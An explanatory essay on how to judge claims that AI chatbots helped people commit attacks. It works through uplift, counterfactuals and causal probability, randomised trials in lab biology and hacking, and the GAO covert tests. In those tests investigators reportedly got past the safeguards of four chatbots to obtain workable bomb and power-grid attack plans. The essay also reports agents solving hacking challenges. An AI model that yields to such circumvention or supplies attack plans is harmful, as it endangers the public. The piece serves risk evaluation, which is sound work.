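# How to Judge Claims That AI Helped Someone Do Harm

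## What uplift means and what would prove it

Police forces, AI companies and journalists have reported cases in which someone consulted a chatbot while preparing a shooting, a bomb or a computer break-in. Every such report raises the question of whether the AI made a difference. Researchers call that difference uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance, speed or scale of success compared with what they would have achieved without AI.

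Public claims rarely use the word "uplift". People say that AI "helped the attacker", which can mean quite different things. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier that killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors had read the chat logs of Phoenix Ikner, the student they have charged with the murders. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT had given "significant advice" (Ars Technica, *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the chatbot had given factual answers that anyone could find across public sources (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*, 2026).

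Both statements can be true, because advice can be significant and still appear on the first page of a web search. Uthmeier was describing what the model gave the gunman, while OpenAI was describing what the gunman could have found without it.

A similar exchange followed in January 2025, after a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. The sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. But Carrier Management (2025) lists searches about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI again answered that the information was already public. These searches don't show whether the device would have been any different without the chatbot.

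### Five claims in one sentence

"AI helped the attacker" runs together five claims, each of which needs its own proof:

- The actor used a model. Account records, a seized laptop or a confession can establish this, provided that the person at the keyboard was the person under suspicion.
- The model gave relevant help. This takes the text of the answers and a reader who knows the field, because a model may refuse, or give an answer that is wrong or useless.
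- The actor used the help in the act. Here an investigator needs a trace that connects the two, such as the same lines of code in the chat and in the malware.
- The act went better than it would have without AI. No log can record this directly, since half of the comparison never happened.
- Harm followed. At Florida State nobody disputes it. In other cases an attacker may gain a good deal from AI and still fail, or succeed at something that hurts no one.

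Forensic scientists faced this kind of problem long before chatbots. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) describes three levels of question in a criminal case: where a piece of physical evidence came from, what action left it there, and whether the defendant committed the offence. An expert may be able to answer only the first. *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities* warns that a court may cause a miscarriage of justice if it mistakes that answer for a finding about what someone did. Chat logs can be misread in the same way. They are strong evidence for actor attribution, the judgement about who carried out an act, at least where the account clearly belongs to the suspect. But they may provide almost no evidence for causal attribution, the judgement about what the AI contributed to the outcome.

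Even when an attacker uses relevant help from an AI, it gives little or no uplift if it is for a step that wasn't holding them back. Phishing is the sending of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, and AI can write those messages fluently. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. A separate industry count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell sharply, which its compilers attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. If losing free web addresses hurt phishers that much, writing the emails was probably not what held them back. The figures are old, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools.

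### The counterfactual, and two kinds of uplift

Any claim of uplift is a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the actor had not had the AI but had kept every other tool, such as web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines uplift as a determined user's advantage over what the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available would allow. It also quotes OpenAI's promise to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards biological threats.

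Whether AI gave an attacker uplift can depend on the counterfactual chosen. A legislator worried about AI in general would imagine the same attacker without any AI models. A company deciding whether to release one more model should imagine the attacker without that model but with competitors' models, which will usually make the measured uplift smaller. Both comparisons are valid, but people who have different ones in mind will misunderstand each other.

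They may also disagree about what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises leading organisations for using the term in contradictory ways. Some use it for any gain in human performance, and others only for gains by people who mean harm. OpenAI, on the rare occasions it used the term, meant the change from one model version to the next. The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because it presupposes improvement, when AI access can also leave people no better off, or worse off. The warning is fair, so uplift can be zero or negative as the term is used below.

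*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) divides uplift into two kinds: capability uplift, an improvement in skill that lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, an increase in the scale and speed of attacks. Capability uplift lets someone do something they could not do before, while throughput uplift lets them do more of what they could already do, or do it faster or more cheaply.

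A team at Google DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and ran an experimental Gemini 2.0 model on 50 hacking challenges, of which it solved 11. They concluded that the AI models of early 2025 mainly added speed and scale, but today's models are far stronger. Google's threat analysts, who study real attackers rather than test scores, reported that state-backed hackers in late 2025 were using AI for research and to write convincing phishing lures quickly. The analysts had not yet seen any of these groups achieve a breakthrough capability.

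The two kinds of uplift are hard to separate in practice. Suppose someone who could have learned to write ransomware in a year does it in a weekend with AI. Whether AI gave them a new capability or only saved them time depends on whether the comparison allows them a year to learn without it. A claim of capability uplift should therefore include a time limit. The question is unsettled for cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that some attackers would be unlikely to act at all without AI, but also that it is unclear whether AI has enabled substantial attacks beyond the attackers' own level of skill.

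### From a group result to a single case

The simplest measure of uplift is p1 minus p0, where p1 is the share of attempts that succeed with AI and p0 is the share that succeed without it. If 12 of 100 attempts succeed with AI and 8 of 100 succeed without it, uplift is 4 percentage points, and the ratio of p1 to p0 is 1.5.

These figures describe groups. After an attack, people ask whether one particular attacker, who had AI and succeeded, would have failed without it. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) contrasts this backward-looking question with the one most studies answer, such as what would happen to Alice if she took a drug. In 1999, the computer scientist Judea Pearl named the backward-looking quantity the probability of necessity. Here, it is the chance that a success achieved with AI would not have happened without it.

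In the example, one third of the people who succeed with AI owe their success to it, assuming that the same 100 people go through both versions of events and that AI never causes a failure. Without AI, 8 of them succeed. With AI, those 8 still succeed, and so do 4 others. AI therefore accounts for 4 of the 12 successes, or (12 − 8)/12 = 1/3.

If AI can cause some attempts to fail, the data give a range for the probability of necessity instead of a single value. A chatbot can mislead a person, or its maker can notice the questions and call the police. If AI caused all 8 people who would have succeeded alone to fail, and enabled 12 others to succeed who would otherwise have failed, the totals would still be 12 and 8. But all 12 successes would have depended on AI, so the probability of necessity would be 1. Tian and Pearl (2013) prove in *Probabilities of Causation* that the simple formula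 gives only a lower bound once such cases are allowed, so the same data fit any value from one third to 1. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the more general point that even the best and most extensive data on groups leave an interval of uncertainty about the individual case, which a bigger trial does not remove.

The other assumption is that the two groups are comparable. They should be in a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without AI, but outside trials they often aren't. The same observed 12 and 8 can then be consistent with different probabilities of necessity. If the people who choose AI are more skilled, and 10 in 100 of them would have succeeded without it, the probability falls to (12 − 10)/12, or one sixth. If they are beginners, and only 2 in 100 would have succeeded without it, the probability rises to five sixths.

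Tian and Pearl also mention that in cases about harmful exposures, courts have often used the rule of thumb that the ratio must exceed 2. This follows from the formula, because when the groups are comparable, a ratio above 2 puts the probability of necessity above one half, which is "more probable than not". A ratio of 1.5 shows only that the probability is at least one third, which isn't enough to conclude that the AI was probably necessary or that it probably wasn't.

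It helps to look at p1 and p0 as well as the gap between them. A rise from 50 successes in 100 to 54 and a rise from 0 to 4 are both uplifts of 4 points, but the formula gives 4/54, about 7%, for the first and 100% for the second. Pure capability uplift looks like the second case, since nobody succeeded before.

Throughput uplift can be missed entirely by p1 minus p0. If a gang breaks into 8 of every 100 companies it attacks, with or without AI, the difference is zero. But if AI lets it attack 300 companies in the time it once needed for 100, it breaks into 24 instead of 8, and two thirds of those break-ins would not have happened without AI. The increase shows up only when successes are counted per month rather than per attempt. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) accounts for this by splitting risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the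 number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. In seven of its nine scenarios, AI raised the estimated total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions, but the four-way split is still useful.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Group results do not account for what investigators found in a particular case. Forensic experts weigh such findings using the likelihood ratio, which here means how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the AI made a difference than if it did not. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains how to multiply the prior odds, a judgement made before seeing the evidence, by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. In court, the expert supplies the ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds.

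Suppose the prior odds that AI made the difference are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Investigators then find a log in which the attacker asks a chatbot a relevant question. Say such a log is 90% likely if the AI made the difference. Say it is still 60% likely if the AI did not, because people planning an attack ask chatbots about all sorts of things, just as they search the web. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 27%.

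Now suppose investigators find a record of the attacker failing at a step, getting an answer from the model and then succeeding. Say this is 50% likely if the AI mattered and 5% likely if it did not. The ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 4 and the probability rises from 20% to about 71%. All these numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. A log showing only that the attacker asked a question barely changes the estimate, however damning it looks in a headline, because it would probably exist whether or not the AI mattered.

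Reading "90% likely if the AI mattered" as "a 90% chance that the AI mattered" is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. In this example, it would turn a 27% chance into a 90% chance.

The 5% figure may also be too low. People who fail at something often succeed at the next try, with or without advice, and the guidelines for AI trials warn that measuring the same person beforehand is no substitute for a separate group without AI. If the attacker had been making steady progress for a week, success after the chatbot's answer might be 25% likely even if the answer was worthless. The ratio would then drop from 10 to 2, and the probability from 71% to 33%.

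The prior matters as much as the ratio, and a trial can help supply it. A probability of necessity of one third gives prior odds of 1 to 2. The failure-then-success record, at its original ratio of 10, would then raise the probability to about 83%. Using a trial this way requires that the attacker resemble its participants, and laboratory volunteers may not be much like a ransomware gang.

### Why the decision sets the standard

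Whether a probability of 27% or 71% is high enough depends on what someone plans to do with it. If acting wrongly causes a loss of A and wrongly failing to act causes a loss of B, acting is the better choice when the probability exceeds A/(A + B).

Banning an innocent user does some harm, but the user can appeal or go elsewhere. If leaving a real attacker's account open is four times as bad, an AI company should ban a user when the probability that they are an attacker is above 20%. Delaying a model's release costs its maker revenue and keeps a useful tool from everyone else. If a needless delay and a harmful release are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If convicting an innocent person is nineteen times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 95%. With these invented ratios, a probability of 27% would justify only the ban, 71% would also justify the delay, and neither would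 justify a conviction.

That sum is valid only if all three decisions depend on the same claim, and they don't. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* criticises an analysis of verdicts for this mistake. The analysis weighed the consequences of conviction and acquittal against the probability that two impressions shared a source, when a verdict should depend on whether the defendant committed the crime. The mismatch can be just as large with AI. A company that bans a user for trying to build a weapon needs to know what the user was attempting, and uplift matters little to that decision. A decision to delay a release requires a forecast about many future users, and p1 minus p0 belongs in that forecast.

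A criminal case concerns one past act, but it can be decided without considering what would have happened without the help. Florida law, as the Florida Attorney General's Office summarises it in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal to it. The summary includes no requirement that the crime would have failed without the aid. OpenAI's reply that the information was public is a good argument against uplift, but it may be a weak defence to a charge under that law.

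### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (2024), by Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Girish Sastry of OpenAI, was an early attempt to organize such evidence. It divides the question of how likely people are to use an AI system for a given malicious purpose into three stages.

Plausibility means that the system can do the thing at all, even once. The usual test is red-teaming, in which testers play an attacker and try to get dangerous output. One success establishes plausibility, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because a better prompt or an added tool might have worked.

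Performance is how well the system does a task, and at what cost, compared with the alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry's cautionary example is a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Policymakers and the press took notice, but nobody had checked whether the students would have done as well with Google, so the exercise established plausibility but not uplift.

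In one experiment that did include a comparison, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. Legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often, so AI was slightly worse than a human writer per letter. The worry is volume, because someone who wants to fake widespread public feeling can have a model write thousands of letters.

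The observed-use stage covers whether people actually use AI to do harm, who they are, exactly what they use it for, and how often. The evidence comes from companies' monitoring, journalists' investigations and incident databases. This is the only stage that doesn't require guessing at attackers' intentions, but it misses undetected use, and the cases investigators catch may differ from those they miss. Past use is also an uncertain guide to how people will use future models.

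The framework is good at stopping people from treating a red-team result as a forecast. Its subject is the likelihood of misuse, though, and none of its stages tells an investigator whether AI made the difference in one attack that has already happened. A thousand observed uses can sit alongside no uplift whatever. For that judgement one has to go back to the five claims and ask which of them a given kind of evidence can reach. Seven kinds come up again and again:

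- Randomised trials, such as the hacking study by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, compare people who work with AI against people who work without it.
- In covert tests investigators pose as ordinary users and record what a chatbot gives them, as US federal investigators did with four chatbots in the exercise described by Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*.
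- Users' and attackers' own accounts are what people say, in interviews, surveys or confessions, about how much AI helped them.
- Provider logs are an AI company's own records of what a user asked and what the model returned or did, the kind of material behind Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*.
- Recovered logs are records of AI use that outside investigators find on an attacker's device or server.
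- Court files contain chat records, testimony and expert opinion that the opposing side has had a chance to attack.
- Incident databases collect many reported cases, and some attach an evidence grade, a label for how well the sources support the claim that AI was involved.

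## Randomised trials in biology and hacking

In a randomised trial, some participants attempt the same tasks without AI, which provides a comparison that every real attack lacks. Two large trials published in 2026 tested skills that worry governments. In one, novices spent eight weeks in a biology laboratory, and in the other, people tried to break into computers. Neither trial produced clear evidence of uplift, but this is easy to misread as evidence that there was none.

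### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had almost no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI and 76 to work without it.

The trial compared novices who had AI and the web with similar novices who had only the web. Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. The AI group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results.

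The participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though nothing they made could cause disease. They had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure a quantity of RNA. Each worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions, with a list of goals but no instructions, and could try a task as often as they liked. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had made them, but the participants inevitably knew whether they were in the group using a chatbot.

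The team's main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three, as did four of the 77 with AI. The table gives the results Hong and colleagues reported for each task. The 95% confidence interval in the last column is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
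|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. By the usual standard, a result is significant if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time when AI has no effect. Cell culture came close, at 5.9%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant, with 80% succeeding with AI and 63% without. This is weaker evidence, because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which group they were in, so those who stayed may no longer be comparable. The team also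 tested several tasks without using a stricter threshold for each. For a new causal claim, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the threshold at 0.5% instead of 5%, and no result here comes near that.

Still, most of the finer measures favour the AI group. It finished cell culture about six days sooner on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Those 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones. Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. It estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it counts for less than the main result, but it uses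 far more of the data.

Between week 2 and week 8, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment was probably not just a reaction to hard tasks. Both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells seems to have been more useful for learning the skill than reading a chatbot's instructions.

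### What the null result rules out

Before the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks, a gap of 21.6 points. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, outside specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting expected 12% and 27%, a gap of 15 points. Both predicted gaps are far above 6.9 points, the top of the interval. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not transform what a novice could do in eight weeks. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about right.

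The same data look much less reassuring as a ratio. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters or more than doubled it. Doubling a 6.6% chance adds only 6.6 percentage points, which is just under the upper limit for the difference. The interval for the ratio also includes 2, above which a success with AI was more likely than not to have depended on it. A court therefore could not use this trial to determine whether the ratio is above or below 2.

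The reason is low statistical power. Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. The power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%, was 73%.

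The null result is only weak evidence against a moderate effect. A trial like this one gives a non-significant result 64% of the time if AI doubles the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI does nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67, so someone who began at even odds between the two possibilities should end at a 40% probability that AI doubles the odds. The result is stronger evidence against the effect that the team had planned for. The trial was meant to have 90% power to detect that effect, so the ratio is about 0.1, and even odds should fall to a probability of roughly 10%.

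A moderate effect would matter if enough people tried. In Hong and colleagues' pooled model, the ratio for the three central tasks is 1.32. Taken at face value, that means 87 successes in every 1,000 attempts instead of 66, and a trial of 153 people is unlikely to detect an increase that small.

AI helped novices far more when the biology tasks were done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on questions and coding problems. Their accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. AI made the odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, entirely above 1. The only exception was a long-form virology exercise, on which the control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, so getting more answers right evidently did not mean doing better at a long procedure, even on paper.

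### Three attack chains

Hacking also takes place on a screen, so AI might help with it more than with laboratory work. Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, tested this in a study commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they asked 157 people, from novices to people with technical backgrounds, to complete three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a whole attack. Half of the participants had AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had none.

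The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed, with or without AI.

Chance can easily produce an 18-point gap in groups of this size. If 40 novices worked with AI and 40 without it, and 48% of the first group and 30% of the second finished, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −3 to 39 points. (These figures are invented, apart from the gap.) The claim that novices gain more than technical people is even less certain, because it compares two uncertain gaps. If the technical groups were the same size and had similar completion rates, the interval for the 13-point difference between the gaps would run from about −17 to 43. RAND labels this finding "limited evidence", and readers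 who quote the 18 and the 5 should include that label.

Evidence from outside the trial suggests the opposite. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a good deal and less skilled teams did worse. But the teams that used AI agents may have differed from the others in many other ways, and the comparison does not separate those differences from the effect of the AI. The RAND figures are imprecise, but the trial randomly assigned who got the AI.

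Novices who finished a RAND challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences weren't significant either, and they are based only on people who finished. If AI helped some slower novices finish who wouldn't have finished without it, their times would lower the AI group's average speed, and the true gain would be larger than 2.2 times.

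AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some of the basics, or some motivation, and they carried on. Hong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the laboratory, where more people in the AI group started tasks and got further through them, but the group did not finish them more often.

### How a task that everyone fails hides uplift

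The tasks in both trials were so hard that most people scored zero whatever help they had. This is called a floor effect, and it means that uplift measured by how many people complete the task is close to zero even if AI improves every step.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and a novice passes each one 40% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with it. The chance of passing all five, and so completing the attack, is 0.4 to the fifth power, or 1%, without AI and 0.5 to the fifth power, or 3%, with it. AI has tripled the chance of success. But a trial with 80 people in each group would produce, on average, about one success without AI and two or three with it, a difference too small for any statistical test to detect.

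AI can also help a lot with four steps of a five-step task and not at all with the fifth. The completion rate then stays at zero, which doesn't show how close participants came to finishing. When a new model solves the last step, measured uplift jumps from zero to nearly the maximum.

Something like this happened to the RAND challenges. A month after publishing the trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs by itself. Using Anthropic models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge and intervened only when processes froze. People in the original trial had eight hours and a chatbot's help, and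 almost none completed the harder chains.

The retest had no novices and no control group, so it was not a trial, but the first trial had already measured how people do on these challenges without AI. If a novice can install the agent and leave it to work, uplift on the harder chains rose from about zero with 2025 chatbots to nearly 100 points with the agents of April 2026. That estimate may be too high, because some novices would find the installation daunting, nobody was defending the target systems, and in one case an AI model saved time by building on a different model's earlier progress against the same target. Even so, the RAND trial is no longer good evidence that AI does little for amateur hackers, because RAND's own retest has superseded it.

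### From volunteers to attackers

Researchers can't recruit terrorists or ransomware gangs, so they study students, professionals and other volunteers. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists this among nine problems that came up in interviews with 16 people who had run such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, seven at least partly about misuse. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity trial worried about whether its tasks resembled real attacks: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

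The most obvious difference between trial participants and real attackers is motivation. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Twenty-five of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as failures. A committed attacker might persist where a student gives up. That would raise success rates both with and without AI, and it might shrink the difference between them if AI works partly by keeping discouraged people going. Encouragement at the start could matter a great deal for someone with a passing interest in doing harm.

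The effect of the time limit is just as hard to judge. The laboratory participants had 156 hours over eight weeks and could not study at home. With another two months, the people in the AI group who had got further might have finished, or the control group might have caught up. Keeping cells alive six days sooner would matter little to an attacker with a year to spare.

The published estimates are probably too low because the participants had little skill with AI. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would show little uplift from AI, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use AI. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training. In the computer-based biology study, AI models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were missing much of the help the models could give.

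A larger trial on lawful work supports this. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (October 2026), Brosch, Langer and colleagues randomly assigned 673 final-year IT apprentices at German vocational schools to work with or without AI. AI raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks chosen to be beyond the apprentices' training. Gains were generally larger for apprentices with above-average AI literacy. The tasks were harmless, and the apprentices were not novices in IT. Still, with more participants and tasks that some of them could do, the trial found the kind of capability uplift that two smaller trials with very hard tasks could not establish.

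Hong and colleagues looked for a link between heavy AI use and success at cell culture, and found none. This is only weak evidence that skill at using AI doesn't matter, because people who are struggling ask more questions, which would hide any benefit of asking.

Safeguards affect the results of the two trials differently. Participants in the laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, so the result may overstate the help an ordinary account would have given them at the time, though it applies to an attacker who has got round the filters. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI had at least one query refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more further attempts. In the computer-based biology study, by contrast, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. An AI company can also change a model's safeguards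 partway through a trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had noticed the same model refusing more often after an update, with no way to go back to the earlier version.

Both trials also left out parts of a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and materials, and their participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. AI might help with the omitted steps, or those steps might stop most people with or without it. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on untested routes.

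The volunteers were also mostly beginners, but an attacker may be more experienced. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review that calls the laboratory evidence mixed, predicts that relevant experts will gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting more than any basic new ability. These gains are throughput uplift, which is hard to measure in a trial that scores novices on whether they finish.

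Randomised trials also lag behind new models. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. Participants got access to GPT-5 two weeks before the trial ended. Repeating the trial for each new model would be slow and costly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The published trials of harmful skills described here therefore cover chatbots from 2025, and the best evidence about newer models comes from retests and reanalyses.

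Even a perfect repeat of the laboratory trial would not directly show how much the risk of an outbreak had changed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its forecasters what it would mean if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, and they thought this would accompany a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is a reminder that an attacker needs more than success in a laboratory exercise.

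### Describing behaviour or testing a hypothesis

There is a case for dropping the hypothesis test and simply describing how people behave differently when they have AI. Before Hong and colleagues' trial, public studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, and a significance test on so few people is close to useless. An observer can still learn from a small group by recording what participants ask, which advice they follow and where they get stuck. Those observations may also remain useful after people have stopped using the model, whereas a yes-or-no answer about a chatbot from 2025 would then be of little use.

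A later study of the laboratory trial provides a good example. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) used the AI group's transcripts and notebooks to examine why so few people had completed the DNA assembly task. In the original analysis, 56 people in that group had requested the right materials and only 12 of them had gone on to succeed, which suggested that the obstacle was poor hands-on skill. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 had begun the hands-on work with a combination of materials and a method that could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%.

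The AI models often gave bad advice at the planning stage, which requires no laboratory skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. Comparing completion rates alone could not have revealed any of this. The improvements are a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated.

But results from AI users are easy to misread without a control group. Someone who had watched only the AI group would have seen 69% of these novices learn to keep human cells alive using chatbots, and might have found that alarming. In the control group, 55% did so with search engines and YouTube. The control group also helps in judging how much the AI's bad advice mattered. About 16% of the AI group completed the DNA assembly task, but only 18% of the control group completed it without AI. Wrong answers may explain why AI didn't help,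 but not why the task was hard.

*Principles and Guidelines* argues for randomised designs mainly because random assignment makes the groups comparable. The comparison works only if the control group doesn't use AI. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 control participants admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because random assignment does not require significance testing. The guidelines recommend moving away from yes-or-no verdicts and towards estimates with intervals. A trial can assign people by chance, report how large the effect might be, and still record every prompt and every failed step, as Hong and colleagues did. Small descriptive studies are useful before such a trial for finding out how many people succeed without AI. The laboratory team overestimated that figure nearly threefold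 despite having pilot data and expert advice, which is a large part of why their eight-week trial of 153 people did not settle the main question.

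## Covert tests of chatbots by investigators

A covert test, in which investigators pose as ordinary users of a chatbot, is much quicker than a randomised trial. The most prominent example is by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress. Its November 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814) describes how investigators obtained attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, said a terrorist could now log on and leave with "a concrete playbook", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The tests are good evidence that a determined person could get relevant help from a chatbot, but poor evidence of how much more it would help them than a search engine would.

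### Four chatbots, one test each

GAO chose two scenarios after talking with experts: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It took the four most used AI platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the experiment only once per platform.

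This random assignment stopped the investigators from matching a particular chatbot with the scenario where it would look worst. Unlike random assignment in a trial, it did not create a group working without AI, since all four tests used a chatbot.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), by the consultant Markus Brinsa, describes the method in more detail. The investigators opened individual accounts under false identities, posing as people with limited knowledge of AI. Their prepared prompts failed on all four platforms, so they improvised and eventually got past the safeguards on each one. GAO had decided beforehand to stop each test once the chatbot gave something that looked workable, or after 24 working hours if it hadn't, and every test took less than 12.

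The 12-hour figure therefore measures how long a professional investigator with prepared material took to get a first usable result. The investigator was posing as a beginner, and a real beginner might have given up after the first refusals. GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

### Who judged the plans feasible

GAO called information viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it. According to Brinsa, the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies who is responsible for keeping operations running. They also visited suggested locations, found and photographed suggested materials, and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told an interviewer the experts had confirmed that the explosives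 would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect.

GAO's visits were a much better check than most red-team exercises get, and they turned up mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked an obstacle at the site. GAO still judged the information from all four platforms sufficient to plan and execute an attack.

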